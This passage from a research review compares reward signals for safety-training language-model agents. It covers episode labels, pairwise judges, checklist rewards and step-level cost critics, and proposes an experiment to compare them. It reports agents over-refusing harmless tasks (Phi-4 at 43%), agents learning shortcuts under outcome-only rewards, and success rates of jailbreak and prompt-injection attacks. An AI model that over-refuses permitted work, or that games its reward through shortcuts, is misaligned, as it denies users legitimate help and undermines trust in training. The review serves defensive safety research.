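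On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, training cut the success rate of forced openings against Llama-2-7B-Chat from 27.1% to 0%. For CodeChameleon, an attack that disguises the request with a form of encryption, the rate fell from 80.2% to 25.5%. Scores on mathematics and programming tests rose or barely changed. Setting α to 0, which removes the safety penalty altogether, left the models much more vulnerable. Zhou and colleagues did not compare the summed penalty with a single score for the finished response, so their results do not show that the token-level detail helped.

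### Finer judgements of whole episodes

A judge that reads a finished episode can distinguish a careful agent from a lucky one without scoring any individual step. Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, built this into a method called MOSAIC. The agent plans, optionally writes a safety check, and then acts or refuses. In training, it attempts each task four times, and a language model compares every pair of complete episodes and picks the safer and more appropriate one. An episode gets 1 point for each win and half a point for each tie:

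reward = comparison points (0 to 3) + format score (0 to 2) − length penalty

Suppose a group for the disk-space task contains four episodes that differ only in safety, and the judge ranks them in the order below.

| Episode | Harm label | GRPO advantage from the label | Comparison points | GRPO advantage from the points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks before gaining write access | 0 | +0.58 | 3 | +1.34 |
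| Runs the backup check | 0 | +0.58 | 2 | +0.45 |
| Skips the check and gets lucky | 0 | +0.58 | 1 | −0.45 |
| Skips the check and deletes the wrong data | 1 | −1.73 | 0 | −1.34 |

The comparisons penalise the lucky episode, which the harm label rewards. They would also give GRPO a training signal if all four episodes ended harmlessly. But GRPO still penalises every step of the lucky episode equally. The number of comparisons also grows from 6 for a group of four to 120 for a group of 16.

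Agarwal and colleagues trained three models on about 2,000 tasks from Agent-SafetyBench and tested them on other benchmarks. For Qwen2.5-7B, the harm score on AgentHarm fell from 0.18 to 0.09, and refusals of harmful tasks rose from 74% to 87%. Phi-4 was overcautious before training. Its refusals of harmless tasks fell from 43% to 19%, but its harm score rose from 0.06 to 0.09.

Qwen2.5-7B was also trained with a judge that scored each episode separately. The trained model's harm score was 0.14, and direct prompt injections succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 42% under pairwise comparisons. The experiment supports comparing episodes over scoring them one at a time, but it doesn't test step-level credit because both judges evaluate whole episodes.

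Loye, Su and colleagues (2026), in *RUBAS*, replaced the single verdict with a checklist. GPT-5.1 wrote the tasks and their criteria, which cover four areas: choice of tools, arguments passed to tools, safety of the final response, and helpfulness. Most criteria are simple programmed checks, such as whether the agent called a required tool. Each area scores 2p − 1, where p is the weighted share of its criteria that the agent satisfies, and the reward is a weighted average of the area scores. Episodes cut off by the token limit get −0.5, and those with an empty reasoning trace in the final response lose 0.6.

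Training used GRPO on 2,353 tasks, with eight attempts per task and at most four turns per attempt. The baselines were hand-written rules adapted from Sha and colleagues and a guard model that gave each episode +1 or −1. The risk figures below are averages over four safety benchmarks, and the tool-use scores come from a function-calling test.

| Training | Qwen3-8B risk, % | Qwen3-8B tool use, % | Qwen3-14B risk, % | Qwen3-14B tool use, % |
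|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 83.7 | 54.8 | 85.3 |
| Hand-written rules | 24.2 | 80.8 | 26.4 | 81.2 |
| Guard model | 26.0 | 79.2 | 27.7 | 82.3 |
| Checklist | 15.9 | 79.5 | 24.8 | 82.5 |

The checklist's lead over the rules was 8.3 points on the smaller model but only 1.6 on the larger one. On a third model, GLM-4.7-Flash, training with the rules or the guard collapsed, and the agent could no longer call tools properly. Training with the checklist still worked.

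The reward that Loye and colleagues call dense covers several criteria but gives one score per episode rather than one per step. Its checks evaluate individual tool calls, and the formula then averages the results. When they removed one area of criteria at a time, dropping the final-response criteria lowered safety by 12.0 points, and dropping the tool-choice criteria lowered it by 5.7. Dropping the argument criteria raised safety by 6.2 points but lowered the tool-use score by 3.8. Information about intermediate actions therefore appears useful even when the training algorithm cannot assign it to the action responsible.

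*AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) also relies on whole-episode verdicts, giving an agent +1 or −1 for safety and +1 or −1 for completing the legitimate part of the task. It trains a second model to invent tasks on which the agent scores badly. This could help with rare harm, because the tasks adapt as the agent improves.

### How much does the density itself contribute?

The best recent evidence for dense credit comes from medicine. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) studies agents that ask for information before committing to a decision. Agents trained with GRPO and an outcome-only reward could learn shortcuts, even when asking was valuable and the starting model sometimes asked useful questions. Denser credit improved and stabilised the main diagnostic result, but it had to suit the task, and more exploration created a trade-off between performance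 on high-risk cases and the burden on mild ones. The study also had exact verifiers and a known best strategy for comparison, which the developer of a server agent would rarely have.

An experiment with gridworlds suggests the opposite. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) tested EPO-Safe, in which a language model attempts a small task several times, reads any danger warnings and rewrites its own instructions, while its weights stay fixed. The experiment had two versions, one in which the warning identifies the dangerous step and one in which the model gets feedback only on the episode as a whole.

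Agents given step-level feedback and agents given episode-level feedback both ended with no dangerous actions in the three gridworlds for which Gallego tabulates the comparison. Episode-level feedback sometimes took longer to work. With it, the agent in a boat-racing game started safely, triggered 45 warnings in the second round, and recovered in the third. The episode-level message also included the number of warnings, so it gave more information than the single bit in the paper's formal definition.

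This suggests that a label for the whole episode can contain enough information to find a hazard in a short, simple task, but it does not show that GRPO could find the hazard as easily. A language model can compare three attempts, notice that only the bad ones crossed a certain square, and write a rule against crossing it. GRPO would have to learn the same pattern by averaging many noisy updates.

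A dense signal can also improve safety without predicting danger. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) trained small driving networks, not language models, using CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a description. The reward included a small bonus when the scene resembled descriptions of safe driving. A separate score for how closely the scene resembled a crash affected the weight on the collision penalty. The table shows how often an episode's collision cost exceeded four times the permitted budget.

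| Test | Without CLIP, % | With CLIP, % | Training runs per method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive, easy | 14.0 | 32.7 | 3 |
| MetaDrive, medium | 26.0 | 28.0 | 5 |
| MetaDrive, hard | 31.6 | 19.4 | 10 |
| Bullet, car | 13.2 | 12.7 | 6 |

The improvement on the hard setting is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the method made driving more dangerous on the easy setting. Part of the improvement may come from inactivity, since 28.6% of hard-setting episodes with CLIP had no collision cost but very little reward, compared with 5.2% without CLIP.

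Tetteh and Fleming then checked whether the scores rose before a collision, using a different racing simulator. They measured how well each score separated the moments just before contact from other moments, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. All 96 results were between 0.149 and 0.497. The crash score was, if anything, lower before a crash. It also had almost no effect on the penalty weight, partly because the method averaged it over each round of training, which removed timing information. A safety improvement therefore does not prove that a dense score gave an early warning.

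### No agent trained on a TD-learned harm critic

No published study appears to train a language-model agent on rewards or advantages from a harm critic trained with temporal-difference learning. The closest studies each lack one part of this procedure.

Pandya and colleagues train their guardrail with temporal-difference learning but, like Mou and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues, do not update the agent's weights. *CLAUSE* (2025) trains agents with separate cost critics to answer questions from a knowledge graph, but its three costs are the number of links used, latency and the number of tokens, none of which measures harm. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses PPO with a learned model of harmfulness and an adjustable penalty weight, but applies it to single answers.

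The method is routine outside language models. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents separate critics for reward and cost as the usual approach, and Tetteh and Fleming train a cost critic for their driving networks. Evidence is still missing on whether the method works when the state is a long text, episodes are expensive and harmful outcomes are rare.

### The comparison that would settle it

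A decisive experiment would train the same agent on the same tasks several times, changing only the safety signal. It would need at least three versions of the signal, and a fourth would show how much of any benefit comes from having more labels and how much from attaching them to the right step.

| Version | Safety signal | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Episode label | C, with the task's average harm rate as the baseline at every step | The starting point |
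| Cost value head | C, divided among the steps using danger estimates | Whether spreading the same label helps |
| Safety process reward model | C, plus a verdict on each step | Whether step labels help |
| Pooled verdicts | C, plus the same verdicts summed over the episode and credited equally to every step | Whether the position of a verdict matters |

All four versions should use the same PPO update and task-reward critic. If the first used GRPO and the others PPO, a difference in results could come from the critic, which helps at some batch sizes but not others. The episode-label version also must not subtract a learned danger estimate from C, because that would give it a cost value head.

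The total penalty for a given harmful episode should be about the same in each version, and the developer should try the same number of safety weights for each.

Equal compute is harder to arrange. The cost value head needs its own training, and the process reward model also needs step labels. As Song and colleagues note, an external judge that scores every turn needs N × T calls for N episodes of T turns, while judging only finished episodes takes a number of calls proportional to N. The episode-label version should get enough extra training episodes to match this additional compute. Also reporting results at equal numbers of episodes would show how much of any difference comes from the compute used for scoring.

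The tasks should have tests that check the sandbox's final state, so that the same model doesn't both supply the reward and judge the outcome. They should also vary in length and in how often harm occurs. If step-level credit works as intended, its advantage should grow from six-step episodes to 50-step ones. A training run with 300 updates of 128 episodes has 38,400 episodes. About 1,900 of them would be harmful at an initial rate of 5%, but only about 38 at a rate of 1 in 1,000, so it would make sense to start with the higher rate.

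The experiment should record tool calls, refusals, questions and completed tasks for every version, because lower harm alone would not show which version is best. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) proves that one form of GRPO gives tool calls negative credit overall if failed episodes contain more tool-call text per turn than successful ones, even when the failures had another cause. Harmful episodes may also involve more tool use, so training on the episode label could discourage tool use in general.

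A more direct test would restart each trained agent from saved prefixes. If training assigned credit to the right steps, the agent should skip the backup check less often at step 4 but still list disk usage at step 1. If training on pooled verdicts produced the same change, the position of the verdicts would not matter.

An 80% chance of distinguishing a harm rate of 1% from one of 0.5%, at the usual 5% significance level, requires about 4,700 test episodes per version. More test episodes cannot compensate for too few training runs. In the driving study, two sets of runs with the same configuration differed by about 7 to 8 percentage points on each MetaDrive setting. In an exact permutation test, the lowest possible one-sided p-value is 0.05 with three runs per version and 0.004 with five.

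Training four versions with five runs each would take 768,000 episodes. At 131,000 tokens per episode, as in the 64-turn software-engineering set-up, that is about 100 billion tokens, not counting scoring or testing. Six-step tasks with turns of similar length would need about a tenth as many tokens, but they would leave out the long episodes where step-level credit should matter most.
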